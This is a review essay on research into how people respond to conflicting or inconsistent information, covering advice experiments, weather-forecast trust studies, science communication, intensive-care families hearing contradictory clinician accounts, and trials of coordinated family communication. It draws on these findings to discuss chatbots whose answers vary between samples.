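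Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, measured both effects. They asked 100 British and American adults to imagine four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine based on what two bloggers said. One group read that both bloggers put the chance of success at 30% to 70%, and the other read that one put it at 30% and the other at 70%. People rated the agreeing bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 and the conflicting bloggers' at 24. The researchers also found the exact chance of success that each person considered as good as the uncertain one. It averaged 45% for the vague information and 38% for the conflicting information. The midpoint was 50% in both cases, so vagueness lowered the figure by about 5 points and conflict lowered it by another 7.

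Some loss of credibility is reasonable here, because if two people give different exact figures, at least one of them must be wrong. Two people who both say "30% to 70%" can both be right.

People may also mind conflicting information more when they can compare it with vague information. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, offered people a sure $5 or a gamble on up to $120, and gave the odds either as a range or as two conflicting figures. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated the two kinds of gamble alike when the alternative was a small certain sum. When they had to choose between a vague and a conflicting version of the same gamble, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one.

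A chatbot user normally sees only the display the developer chose, which resembles the first situation. But each of Zhu and colleagues' groups also saw only one kind of information, and the group that saw conflicting information still valued the option less. Participants may have been more suspicious of bloggers who claimed to have run their own trials than of a gamble.

### Advisers who disagree

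Psychologists often study advice by having one person, called the judge, make a decision after hearing from several advisers. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) studied conflict in this arrangement in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Budescu and colleagues later studied it with financial experts (summarized in Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021). People were less confident in their own decisions when the experts differed. They averaged the predictions rather than following one expert.

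People can average conflicting estimates of a share price, but they can't average "wait" and "go" because there is no option halfway between them. Averaging would work if the chatbot gave conflicting probabilities, such as a 5% and a 15% chance of an emergency.

We can't tell from lower confidence whether the decisions got better. *When disagreement facilitates performance in judgment tasks* (1982) reports an experiment on people who interpreted the same information differently, much as samples from one model can differ on the same input. Disagreement helped people adjust their judgments appropriately in some conditions but not in others.

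### A forecast that changes overnight

Weather forecasters sometimes hesitate to revise a forecast because they fear the public will trust them less. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) compared the effects on trust of changing a forecast and of getting it wrong. In three experiments, a total of 683 students advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each decision, they saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday from the same provider, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They were to advise closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in heavy snow, and those with enough points left at the end earned cash.

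The table gives the loss of trust as Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Cause of the lower trust | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's forecast was wrong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| The forecast had changed, rated after the outcome | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| The forecast had changed, rated before the outcome | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

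Being wrong did more damage than changing the forecast in every experiment, but the gap was smallest in the third. Every change in that experiment crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice a student would give, which makes it the closest match to a chatbot that moves from "wait" to "go". The third experiment may also understate the damage from being wrong, because Monday's forecast had been right in half of the cases where Tuesday's was wrong.

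In the first two experiments, students trusted a forecast significantly more when it changed and proved right than when it stayed the same and proved wrong. In the third, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Students were also more cautious when the forecast had changed. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they advised closing 9% of the time if Monday's forecast had been the same and 23% if it had been different. Monday's forecasts averaged four inches in both cases, so the change itself caused the extra caution.

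Students relied almost entirely on the later forecast. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by 0.13 inches at most. This is sensible with weather, because forecasts usually improve as the day approaches, but it would be a mistake with a chatbot that has learned nothing new between answers. If the person with the pain hears "wait", "wait" and "go" and treats the last answer as an update, the decision depends on the random order of the answers.

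The forecasts in those experiments were artificial, and exactly half of them were wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, repeated the task with forecasts from historical records. The 398 students made 130 decisions each, and half of the students also saw the probability of six or more inches. Changes in the forecast raised trust, although the researchers had predicted the opposite, and the increase was larger when students saw the probabilities. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change alerted people to the uncertainty. Students may also have noticed that real revisions tend to improve the forecast.

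In the first of the 2020 experiments, showing probabilities made no difference. Those probabilities were meaningless, since heavy snow fell half the time whether the forecast put the chance at 30% or 60%. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that a stated probability protects trust only if it is calibrated, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Two forecasters at the same time

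Su and colleagues gave the same task to 349 students but showed them two forecasts from different providers side by side. In half of the main cases, the forecasts differed by two inches, with one on each side of the six-inch line.

| | Forecasters agreed | Forecasters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the outcome (1–6) | 3.11 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own decision (six-point scale) | 3.27 | 2.93 |
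| Width of the range of snowfall that would not surprise them | 2.7 inches | 3.2 inches |
| Advised closing | 57% | 63% |

Disagreement reduced people's confidence in their own decisions more than their trust in the forecasters. Students' estimates stayed close to the average of the two forecasts but leaned slightly towards the higher one, which is safer when staying open in heavy snow is the worse mistake.

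Once students knew the outcome, they rated their trust in accurate forecasts at 3.51 on average and in inaccurate ones at 2.40, while disagreement had no significant overall effect. They trusted an inaccurate forecast slightly more if the other forecaster had disagreed (2.49) than if both had said the same (2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that disagreement had prepared people for an error. If that holds for chatbots, hiding a disagreement protects trust only until the answer turns out to be wrong.

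The experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of decisions. Closing a school is the better choice whenever the chance of heavy snow is above one in three, and in the main cases that chance was one in two regardless of the forecasts. Closing every school would have left a student with 72 points, and the average student finished with 72.28. The extra caution did no harm, but only because the forecasts in those cases did not help predict heavy snow.

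### Scientists who disagree and scientists who give a range

The nearest human comparison to a chatbot that states its doubt in a single reply comes from science communication. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments from 48 articles, with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared a message that mentioned uncertainty with one that did not. The review separates disagreement among experts or evidence from ranges, probabilities and error margins, and from general admissions that knowledge is incomplete or may change.

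Disagreement had the worst record. The review lists negative effects for 17 of the 29 articles that tested it. But in seven of those 17, the only overall effect was that people felt less certain or thought scientists were less certain. That is a reasonable response to hearing that scientists disagree, unless the message exaggerates the disagreement. Only four found a loss of trust or credibility.

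Gustafson and Rice conclude that disagreement never had a positive overall effect and that ranges and probabilities never had a negative one. Their table contains an exception to each conclusion. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In Johnson and Slovic's experiments on chemical hazards, giving a range raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. A chatbot that reports an 80% chance that waiting is safe might likewise seem more honest but less expert.

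Comparing experiments can mislead, because those on disagreement may have used more sensitive topics. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, avoided this problem by testing all the types of uncertainty in one study, with a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Only disagreement had significant negative effects, and only in messages about climate change, not in those about the labeling of genetically modified food or hazards from machinery.

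The average effect is also small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found an effect of −0.12 for communicating disagreement, on the scale used for the snow experiments. But a small average can include opposite reactions. In one experiment in Gustafson and Rice's review, reports that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed.

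### Disagreement with and without a reason

Do people object to disagreement itself, or to disagreement that nobody has explained? Zhu and colleagues came close to testing this in two further experiments about the medicine. In one, 195 people learned that the two sources were doctors, that they were politicians, or nothing about their occupation. These are the average credibility ratings, out of 100:

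| Occupation of both sources | Both say 30–70% | One says 30%, the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | 49 | 38 |
| Doctors | 62 | 51 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 |

People rated doctors who disagreed about as credible as strangers who agreed, but disagreement lowered credibility as much for doctors as for strangers. Across all the groups, 36% of people did not rate the conflicting sources as less credible, and these people tended to be more trusting in general.

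In the other experiment, 240 people first rated two strangers who agreed and then two sources who conflicted. Some participants learned that the conflicting sources were doctors only after rating them once. In this group, credibility fell from 54 for the agreeing strangers to 39 for the conflicting sources, then rose to 55 after participants learned the sources were doctors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that restoring credibility can eliminate the harm from conflict. A narrower reading fits the table better, in which disagreement still lowers credibility but a good credential can make up for the loss.

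Credentials don't explain why experts disagree. The snow experiments offer indirect evidence about the effect of knowing the reason, because people already know why forecasts change. When the forecasts were realistic, a change did not reduce trust. Gustafson and Rice's review also describes an experiment where people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate research than people who expected absolute truths. The evidence as a whole suggests that disagreement reduces trust slightly, and more when people blame the source for it. Neither the snow experiments nor those by Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by explaining the disagreement to one group and not to another.

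An explanation may do less to restore trust in a chatbot than in a forecaster. A forecaster can say that new measurements came in overnight, which gives people a reason to trust the later forecast. Telling people that chance plays a part in every chatbot answer gives them no reason to trust either answer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched a video about how language models produce text were less willing to follow contradictory replies. That may be the right response, but it means developers cannot count on an honest explanation to restore trust. An explanation that names a missing fact, such as whether the pain has moved, would be more useful because the person can check it.

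### One source or two

Burgeno and Joslyn argue that an inconsistency reflects more directly on a source that contradicts itself than on one that disagrees with another source. When two forecasters disagree, one of them may still be reliable, but a forecaster who reverses a forecast has certainly been wrong once.

Their third experiment and the one by Su and colleagues can be roughly compared because both used the same task and two-inch differences that crossed the six-inch line. Before students knew the outcome, a forecaster's change of mind lowered trust by 0.32 points on a six-point scale, and a disagreement between two forecasters lowered it by 0.16. After the outcome, the change of mind still lowered trust by about 0.35 points, while the disagreement had no significant overall effect. People seem to judge inconsistency more harshly when it comes from one source, but the two experiments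 used different students, and one showed the forecasts in sequence while the other showed them together.

If the same is true of AI, a developer could protect trust by presenting several answers from one model as if they came from separate advisers, but that would mislead people about how independent the answers are.

Both snow experiments also concerned forecasts, and Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may tolerate conflicting advice less well than conflicting forecasts. They cite a survey after Hurricane Katrina that linked conflicting evacuation orders to African Americans' decisions not to leave New Orleans. In the laboratory, conflicting snowfall figures made people more cautious. "Wait" and "go" are more like evacuation orders than snowfall forecasts, so a person who receives both may do nothing, which here means waiting.

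## What intensive-care families report when clinicians contradict each other

Relatives of intensive-care patients may hear conflicting accounts before making grave decisions about the patient's care. These patients could die without constant monitoring or machines that support failing organs. *Surrogate Trust in the Intensive Care Unit* (Kazi, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 95% of critically ill adults cannot make their own medical decisions. Doctors therefore turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who may have to agree to an operation or to ending treatment within days.

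The evidence about these families comes mostly from questionnaires and interviews. No study randomly assigned families to hear clinicians contradict each other, and the surveys depend on what relatives noticed and remembered.

### How a family comes to hear different accounts

Suppose a woman's father has pneumonia and is on a ventilator. In the morning, a lung specialist tells her that his oxygen levels have improved. At noon, a nurse says that he had a bad night. That evening, a doctor she has never met says that his kidneys are failing and asks what he would have wanted. All three statements can be true, but she has to work out whether her father is recovering or dying.

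Families in intensive care are likely to have days when clinicians contradict each other. Kazi and colleagues note that doctors there have often not met the family before, and that complex illnesses can require several specialists. *Medical Professionals' Treatment Decisions for Critical Patients With Ambiguous Treatment Wishes* (2025) describes how an intensive-care doctor and a doctor from another department may share a patient, with no single person in charge.

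Families may never speak to some of the clinicians who advise on a patient's care. *Measuring the quality of inpatient specialist consultation in the intensive care unit* (Roche, Reichheld and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey at an American medical center in which 40 of 60 relatives had no direct communication with the specialist team that the unit had consulted. Those 40 could have learned the team's opinion only from someone else.

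Staff may also leave things out. Nurses in *Informational Support to Family Members of Intensive Care Unit Patients* thought it unnecessary to tell distressed relatives everything, and one acknowledged that incomplete information from nurses could lead to contradictions. If a nurse says "he's stable" and a doctor says a day later "he's stable, but he may not wake up", the two statements are consistent, but the family may feel that somebody misled them.

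### How many families report a contradiction

Estimates of how many family members report contradictory information range from about one in nine to one in four. Pochard, Azoulay and colleagues (2001), in *Symptoms of anxiety and depression in family members*, surveyed visitors to French intensive-care units and included a yes-or-no question about whether they had received contradictory information. Rusinova, Kukal and colleagues (2014), in *Limited family members/staff communication in intensive care units*, did the same in the Czech and Slovak Republics. Hwang, Yagoda and colleagues (2014), in *Consistency of communication among intensive care unit staff*, asked relatives at a university hospital about "inconsistent" information.

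| Study | Relatives | Period covered | Reported a contradiction or inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochard and colleagues | 920, in 43 units | Up to day 3–5 | 11.7% |
| Rusinova and colleagues | 405, in 22 units | Up to day 3 or later | 17.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 124, in 2 units | Whole stay | 25.0% |

A longer stay brings more conversations and so more chances for two of them to conflict, just as a larger panel of AI advisers is more likely to split. But length of stay can't fully explain the difference, because about three quarters of the people who reported inconsistencies to Hwang and colleagues said they occurred within the first 48 hours. Those people alone were about 18% of all respondents, still more than the French figure. The word "inconsistent" may also have prompted people to count milder differences, and the hospitals may have differed.

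None of these percentages measures how serious the contradictions were. A relative could answer "yes" because two doctors disagreed about whether the patient would survive, or because two nurses gave different visiting hours.

### How families rate consistency

Researchers can also study the problem with the FS-ICU 24, a 24-item questionnaire that many hospitals use to measure relatives' satisfaction with care and decision-making. In one item, relatives grade "the consistency of information provided to you about your family member's condition" from excellent to poor. A note in brackets explains: "Did you get a similar story from the doctor, nurse, etc." *Family Satisfaction with Care in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wright, 2015) reproduces the wording.

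The item measures only agreement among staff, so a unit would merit a grade of "excellent" even if everyone on it gave the family the same mistaken prognosis.

Haave, Bakke and Schröder (2021), in *Family satisfaction in the intensive care unit, a cross-sectional study from Norway*, analyzed 57 of these questionnaires from two units. Consistency scored 62.3, the third-lowest of the 24 scores, on a scale where 50 means "good" and 75 means "very good". Only eight people (14%) chose "excellent". Families were much less happy with how often doctors talked to them, which scored 46.5.

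Haave and colleagues identified consistency as a priority for improvement because it correlated strongly with overall satisfaction and few people rated it excellent. Some of that correlation is automatic, since the overall score includes the consistency item. The sample is also small, and the researchers could use only about a third of the 165 questionnaires they sent out.

Families of patients who had died rated consistency higher than families of survivors did, and were more satisfied with how often doctors spoke to them. Haave and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that staff make an extra effort as death approaches. Clinicians may also have less to disagree about once the outcome is clear.

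In Israel, a court generally has to appoint a legal guardian before non-urgent surgery on a patient who can't consent and has left no instructions. Kuniavsky, DeKeyser Ganz and colleagues (2012), in *The legal guardians' dilemma*, surveyed 64 such guardians, nearly all of whom were deciding about a tracheotomy, an opening in the windpipe for a breathing tube. About 83% rated the ease of getting information as very good or excellent, and 80% rated its honesty that highly, but only 66% gave its consistency a similar rating.

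### Contradictions, satisfaction and depression

People often cite two findings from the French survey against contradictory communication. In 2001, Azoulay and colleagues reported that the absence of perceived contradictions was one of seven factors that predicted relatives' satisfaction, and Pochard and colleagues linked perceived contradictions to symptoms of depression. Both analyses covered 920 relatives in 43 units and came from the same network of researchers, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

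Pochard and colleagues measured symptoms with a standard 14-item questionnaire. Of the 836 relatives who completed it, 69% had symptoms of anxiety and 35% had symptoms of depression. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.67 times as high among relatives who reported contradictions (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.75, p = 0.04). That corresponds to symptoms in roughly 46% of those relatives, compared with 34% of the others. Contradictions had no significant link to anxiety.

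The difference would matter if it were real and the contradictions had caused it. But the lower end of the interval is barely above 1, the value that would mean no association, and the researchers tested many other possible factors. Depression may also have come first. Pochard and colleagues acknowledge that depression may impair understanding, and that some relatives may have perceived contradictions because they had not understood what staff told them.

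Rusinova and colleagues did not reproduce the link, as their lists of factors associated with anxiety or depression do not include contradictory information. This isn't strong evidence against the French result, because a survey of their size would miss an effect that strong about half the time.

Rusinova and colleagues also found that relatives with symptoms of depression were more satisfied with care and communication than other relatives, so satisfaction is a poor guide to how a family is coping. The finding was unexpected because depression might be thought to make people judge everything more harshly, including how well staff agree. They suggest that depressed relatives may have appreciated any information that helped them cope, or thought it improper to criticize free care.

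Another French result depends less on how relatives interpreted conversations. About a third of the units held no regular meetings where doctors and nurses discussed the needs of patients and families, and the odds of anxiety were 1.36 times as high among relatives at those units. Such meetings could reduce contradictions, but units that hold them may also be better run in other ways. Trials that change how staff communicate can test more directly whether communication affects anxiety.

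### What relatives say in interviews

*Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care* summarizes a 2018 American interview study of 52 surrogates for patients with bleeding in the brain. Conflicting prognoses left surrogates distressed or frustrated. Some were also confused because staff used different terms for the diagnosis. Clinicians could easily overlook this problem when they agree with one another.

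Families can also face contradictions after a patient leaves intensive care. In *Relatives' experiences of care encounters in the general ward after ICU discharge* (2023), relatives described nurses contradicting each other. They became more confused and anxious when they could not tell "who was telling the truth". That phrase suggests that a contradiction can make people doubt the honesty of staff as well as their knowledge.

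Families may also worry about how well the whole team is working together. Kusterbeck quotes the ethics consultant Hilary Mabel, who says families tell her they have this worry when doctors and teams seem not to be "on the same page". This is one person's professional experience, but families do have a reason for concern that chatbot users don't. Clinicians who give different accounts may also be working from different plans for the patient, whereas contradictory chatbot answers don't mean that anyone is carrying out contradictory treatment.

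Families do not always want a single spokesperson. Researchers at three American medical centers interviewed 47 surrogates, 45 clinicians and 26 experts about how staff should discuss a poor prognosis. Nearly all participants (96%, both overall and among surrogates) said different professions need to coordinate. They generally wanted doctors to give the prognosis first, and nurses, social workers and chaplains to then explain it and help the family absorb it. A familiar nurse in the room could make families more willing to trust what a doctor said.

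The interviewers asked for advice about good communication, so the 96% is not the share of families who had heard a contradiction. Interviewees also disagreed about how to express uncertainty. Two thirds of the surrogates said that numerical estimates could be helpful, but only two of the 17 doctors did. One surrogate objected that "you're not a statistic", while another found numbers comforting.

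Many families accept uncertainty when a doctor states it openly. Relias Media's *The One Thing Certain in the ICU Is Uncertainty* describes interviews in which 87% of surrogates wanted doctors to discuss the prognosis even if it was uncertain. They saw some uncertainty as unavoidable, and the discussion helped them trust the doctor. This fits the experiments in which people preferred two sources that shared a vague estimate to two that gave conflicting precise ones. However, the surrogates were describing what they wanted from a doctor, and the interviewers did not compare their reactions to an uncertain doctor and to two doctors who disagreed.

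For *Interpersonal Communication in Intensive Care Units*, Ozgultekin, Yilmaz Altuntas and Birtan (2025) interviewed 23 relatives of intensive-care patients in Istanbul and concluded that consistent information can maintain trust even when the news is bad. But they excluded patients at severe risk of death and chose relatives of patients who would probably survive, so the interviews provide little evidence about how families react to the worst news.

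### Did the clinicians really contradict each other?

A relative who reports a contradiction may have misunderstood one of the speakers. *Conflicts on Prognosis Occur Over Half the Time* describes a study, led by the doctor Douglas White, that compared surrogates' expectations with those of the patient's physician. The surrogate had misunderstood the physician in 103 of the 110 cases where their expectations differed. In 65 of those 103, the surrogate also held a different belief about the patient's chances. If two doctors agree but a surrogate misunderstands one of them, the surrogate will think they disagree.

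People may not realize they have misunderstood. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* (2025), 88% of 325 surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of 351 physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. Both figures reflect opinions. Rusinova and colleagues had a doctor check each relative's understanding in an interview, and about 61% failed to understand the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis.

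Different ways of speaking can also sound like different opinions. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* (2020) is an online randomized trial with relatives of people who had COPD, a chronic lung disease. In the simulation, a relative asked an intensive-care doctor what was most likely to happen. Participants thought the doctor was more optimistic when he or she answered indirectly or turned to the patient's goals than when the answer was direct. They were about equally confident in their interpretation whichever reply they heard.

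Suppose two doctors both expect the daughter's father to die. If one says so and the other replies, "Let's talk about what matters most to him", she may conclude that the second is more hopeful. The trial did not present both replies to the same person, so it doesn't show that people would call them contradictory, but it does show how doctors who agree could seem to contradict each other.

The patient's condition may also have changed between conversations, so "he's improving" on Monday and "he's dying" on Thursday can both have been accurate at the time. Weather forecasts also change with new evidence, but families may have more trouble than forecast users recognizing that this is the reason for the change. A yes-or-no question about contradictory information cannot distinguish an updated prognosis from a real disagreement.

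A family that hears hope from the doctor and doubt from the nurse may have understood both correctly, because clinicians sometimes do disagree. According to *Prolonging life and delaying death* (2009), nurses are commonly more pessimistic than doctors about patients' prospects, especially when they see intensive treatment as futile.

Families can also miss real contradictions. A son who visits in the morning and a daughter who visits in the evening may hear opposite accounts and never compare them. Doctors' accounts can't be assumed to be correct either, because doctors may notice less than others do. *Conflict in intensive care units* (2026) reports that physicians describe conflict with families far less often than surrogates or nurses do, though this finding concerns open conflict rather than inconsistent information.

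Researchers could measure how often clinicians contradict one another by recording what each clinician tells a family during the patient's stay. Reviewers who have not seen the family's questionnaire could then compare the recordings with the medical notes from the same day. This would separate real disagreements from updates and misunderstandings, and show which disagreements families noticed.

### The effect on trust and decisions

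Hwang and colleagues came closest to asking about decisions. Of the 31 people who reported inconsistent information, six (19.4%) said it had affected their satisfaction and three (9.7%) said it had made decisions difficult. With so few people, the true share who found decisions harder could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

All of the patients in that study left intensive care alive, so it excluded families who had agreed to end treatment and whose relative then died in the unit. Contradictions might have mattered most to those families. A surrogate who finds a decision difficult also isn't necessarily making a bad one, and may struggle because they understand how uncertain the situation is.

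The Israeli survey concerned an actual decision, but about 94% of the guardians said the whole family had agreed to the procedure, so there was almost no variation in agreement that inconsistency could explain. Guardians who were more satisfied with the information tended to be more satisfied with the decision-making process (correlation 0.58), but the information score combined consistency with four other items, and both scores came from the same questionnaire.

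*Current status and influencing factors of decision conflict among surrogate decision-makers* (2026) uses a more direct measure, decision conflict, which is how uncertain surrogates feel about which option to choose. Surrogates of patients with severe brain injuries reported less decision conflict when they had taken a greater part in the decision. A useful next study would compare decision conflict between families who had and had not received contradictory information, although a surrogate can also feel certain about a poor choice.

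Direct evidence on trust is just as limited. Kazi and colleagues gave surrogates trust questionnaires but did not ask whether doctors had contradicted each other. On a five-point scale, surrogates rated doctors' competence at 4.41 and their values, such as honesty and reliability, at 4.16. The lowest score, 3.81, was for trusting doctors to admit a mistake. The interviews on the general ward suggest that contradictions mainly make families question clinicians' honesty. If that is also true in intensive care, contradictions would damage trust in doctors' values, which was already lower than trust in their competence. Even that difference is uncertain, because only 27 surrogates took part, a third of those approached.

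A surrogate's decision is good mainly if it matches what the patient would have wanted and rests on a realistic view of the likely outcome. Just under half of the Israeli guardians knew the patient's preferences about invasive procedures, and consistent information from clinicians would not have helped the rest learn them.

A contradiction could even improve a decision. *Prolonging life and delaying death* warns that clinicians are generally poor at predicting survival by judgment alone, despite appearing confident, and that a doctor's pessimism can help bring about the predicted death. Hearing a nurse and a doctor disagree gives a family a reason to ask how sure each of them is, which the family would not have if everyone made the same overconfident prediction.

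But families can also overreact to a disagreement. In the study led by White, surrogates' estimates of the prognosis were much more accurate than chance, and physicians' estimates were significantly more accurate than the surrogates'. A surrogate who stops listening to the doctors because two of them disagreed is therefore usually relying on their own less accurate judgment.

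## Trials of coordinated communication in intensive care, and what carries over to AI

If contradictory accounts harm families, families should fare better when hospitals coordinate what staff tell them. Surveys that link contradictions with distress can't show that the contradictions caused it, because distressed relatives may perceive more contradictions. Randomized trials are stronger evidence, but each of the five described here changed several things at once, so none shows the effect of consistent messages alone.

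### Five trials

The clearest benefit came from a trial with relatives of 126 dying patients at 22 French intensive-care units. *A communication strategy and brochure for relatives of patients dying* (2007) reports that researchers randomly assigned relatives to the usual end-of-life conference with staff or to a new format, which included a brochure on bereavement and five aims for clinicians. *Improving the intensive care experience from the perspectives of different stakeholders* lists these aims: value what relatives say, acknowledge their emotions, listen, understand the patient as a person, and draw out questions. Three months after the death, 45% of the relatives who had the new format showed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of the others. For depression, the figures were 29% and 56%.

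More consistent information is unlikely to explain much of the benefit, since both groups had a conference. The typical conference lasted 30 minutes instead of 20, and relatives spoke for 14 minutes instead of 5, so clinicians talked for about as long in both groups. The benefit probably came from the extra time for relatives to talk, the brochure or both.

A trial published in 2016 brought outside specialists in palliative care, which relieves suffering and supports families in serious illness, into four American intensive care units. It enrolled 365 surrogates of 256 patients who had needed a ventilator for at least a week. All the surrogates received a brochure about prolonged critical illness, and half of the patients' families were also meant to have at least two meetings with a palliative care doctor and nurse practitioner. The specialists first talked to the unit's doctors about the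 patient's prognosis and earlier conversations with the family, which should have helped the two teams give consistent messages. But the unit's doctors attended fewer than one in ten of these meetings and continued to hold their own.

The extra meetings did not reduce anxiety or depression. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were slightly worse with them (25.9 against 21.3 on a scale from 0 to 88), though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495). The researchers suggested that communication might have been discordant because the unit's doctors were absent, so a program meant to inform families may have given them one more account to reconcile. Tulsky, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in Relias Media's *Study*, warning that disclosing a prognosis outside an established therapeutic relationship can be harmful. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, or whether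 the meetings did any harm.

PARTNER, an American trial published in 2018, relied on the units' own staff. *Impact of a family support intervention on hospitalization costs and hospital readmissions* (Andersen, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Four to six nurses in each unit took a 12-hour communication course. Nurses then met families daily and arranged meetings with clinicians from several professions within 48 hours and every five to seven days after that. Five units switched from usual care to the new system in random order, and 1,420 patients took part.

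PARTNER is one of the closer tests of coordination because regular joint meetings give staff a chance to agree on their message. Surrogates rated communication higher under the new system (69.1 against 62.7 out of 100), but they were no less distressed six months later. Patients who died spent less time in intensive care, an average of 4.4 days instead of 6.8. Their families may have decided sooner to end treatment, which would be an improvement only if the patients would have wanted it. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, which pooled 13 trials with 10,453 patients, found a similar pattern. Stays were about two days shorter among patients who died, overall mortality did not change, and effects on surrogates were inconsistent.

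*A randomised controlled trial of a nurse facilitator to promote communication* (Kentish-Barnes, Azoulay and colleagues, 2024) tested using a nurse as a go-between for relatives and doctors. The trial included 385 patients, each with one relative, at five French units. The nurse helped relatives prepare questions for the doctor, joined them at meetings, and talked to both sides afterwards. The nurse also explained information again when relatives needed it, and stayed in touch for three months. The typical family had two formal meetings with staff instead of one.

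The facilitator made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. The share of patients who received the kind of care their relatives thought they would want was also similar, at about 44% in both groups at six months. An earlier trial of a nurse facilitator had found less depression at six months, so the idea may work in some settings. In the French units, staff already met on the third day to review each patient, which left less for a facilitator to improve. The pandemic also restricted visits, and a third of relatives had dropped out of the study by six months. Kentish-Barnes and colleagues add that facilitators may have put some distance between families and the medical team.

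The newest of these trials, *Nurse-Led Family Support Intervention for Families of Critically Ill Patients* (Naef, Jeitziner and colleagues, 2025), randomized 16 Swiss units with 885 relatives. Half of the units appointed "family nurses", who supported relatives, coordinated care and arranged joint meetings with other staff. Relatives in those units rated communication at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.45 in the other units. Their overall satisfaction was only 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, which Naef and colleagues call a clinically uncertain difference. Staff knew which system their unit was using, and relatives may have known too.

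Four of the five trials used the same questionnaire for anxiety and depression. Scores run from 0 to 42, and lower is better.

| Trial | What families received | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French end-of-life conferences, 2007 | Longer conferences, more time to talk, a brochure | 11 | 17 |
| American palliative-care meetings, 2016 | Meetings with outside specialists | 12.2 | 11.4 |
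| PARTNER, 2018 | Daily contact with trained nurses, regular joint meetings | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| French nurse facilitator, 2024 | A go-between for three months | 9 | 8 |

The French scores are medians and the American ones are averages. The first two rows show results at three months and the last two at six.

Families seem to notice better communication, but it has rarely reduced their distress. The exception was among relatives of dying patients, for whom a single conversation may matter more. Whether consistent messages help is still unknown. The palliative-care trial used the satisfaction questionnaire that covers consistency, but its published results give only combined scores. A direct test would randomly assign some units to hold a short staff meeting before each conversation with a family, and change nothing else. The next American trial, described in *Protocol for a Randomized Trial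 of a Scalable, Interactive Tool* (2026), won't provide that test because it will compare another bundle of support with usual care for 370 patients.

### The advice to agree first

Hospitals already have guidance, although that test has not been done. *Making Family-Centered Care for Adults in the ICU a Reality* recommends that each team choose a point person to talk to the family regularly, and that this person's word count as official when messages are mixed. *Involvement of ICU families in decisions* recommends a formal meeting, planned on the third day, at which relatives say in their own words what they know and staff correct any errors. Doctors and nurses also tell the family that they are available together to answer questions. Such a meeting can deal with misunderstandings as well as real contradictions, because staff hear what the family thinks they said.

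The main argument for a single message is that relatives are in no condition to judge a medical dispute. Azoulay, Chaize and Kentish-Barnes (2014), in the same review, report that about half of relatives have difficulty understanding what staff tell them, and that more than half of the families in one French study did not want to share in medical decisions. Sharing in these decisions may also distress them. In *Risk of post-traumatic stress symptoms in family members* (2005), a study of 284 relatives, 33% had symptoms that suggested a risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 82% of those who had shared in end-of-life decisions. If making decisions is this distressing, having to choose between doctors who disagree could add to the distress.

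These figures don't show that making the decision caused the symptoms. Relatives who share in end-of-life decisions are usually facing a death, and the rate was already 60% among all relatives of patients who died after such a decision. The same study found symptoms in 48% of relatives who felt they had received incomplete information, which is a reason not to simplify the message by leaving things out.

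An official spokesperson also makes the message consistent without making it more accurate. If everyone else defers to a spokesperson who is too hopeful, the family has less reason to question the prognosis.

### The case for candor

Evans and colleagues interviewed 179 surrogates, most of whom wanted doctors to discuss even an uncertain prognosis, according to a summary by Relias Media. They thought that hearing about the uncertainty left room for hope and let them prepare for the worst. Many also suggested that doctors avoid absolute predictions, use percentages or ranges, and explain that the chances can change.

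About 12% thought that doctors should avoid discussing an uncertain prognosis, although some of them would have accepted a discussion later or in a different form. Staff can ask each family how much it wants to know, so a hospital doesn't need one rule for everyone. Doctors may still avoid the subject. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study that scored decisions in recorded end-of-life conferences on ten elements of shared decision-making, including discussing uncertainty. Only one of 51 decisions included all ten.

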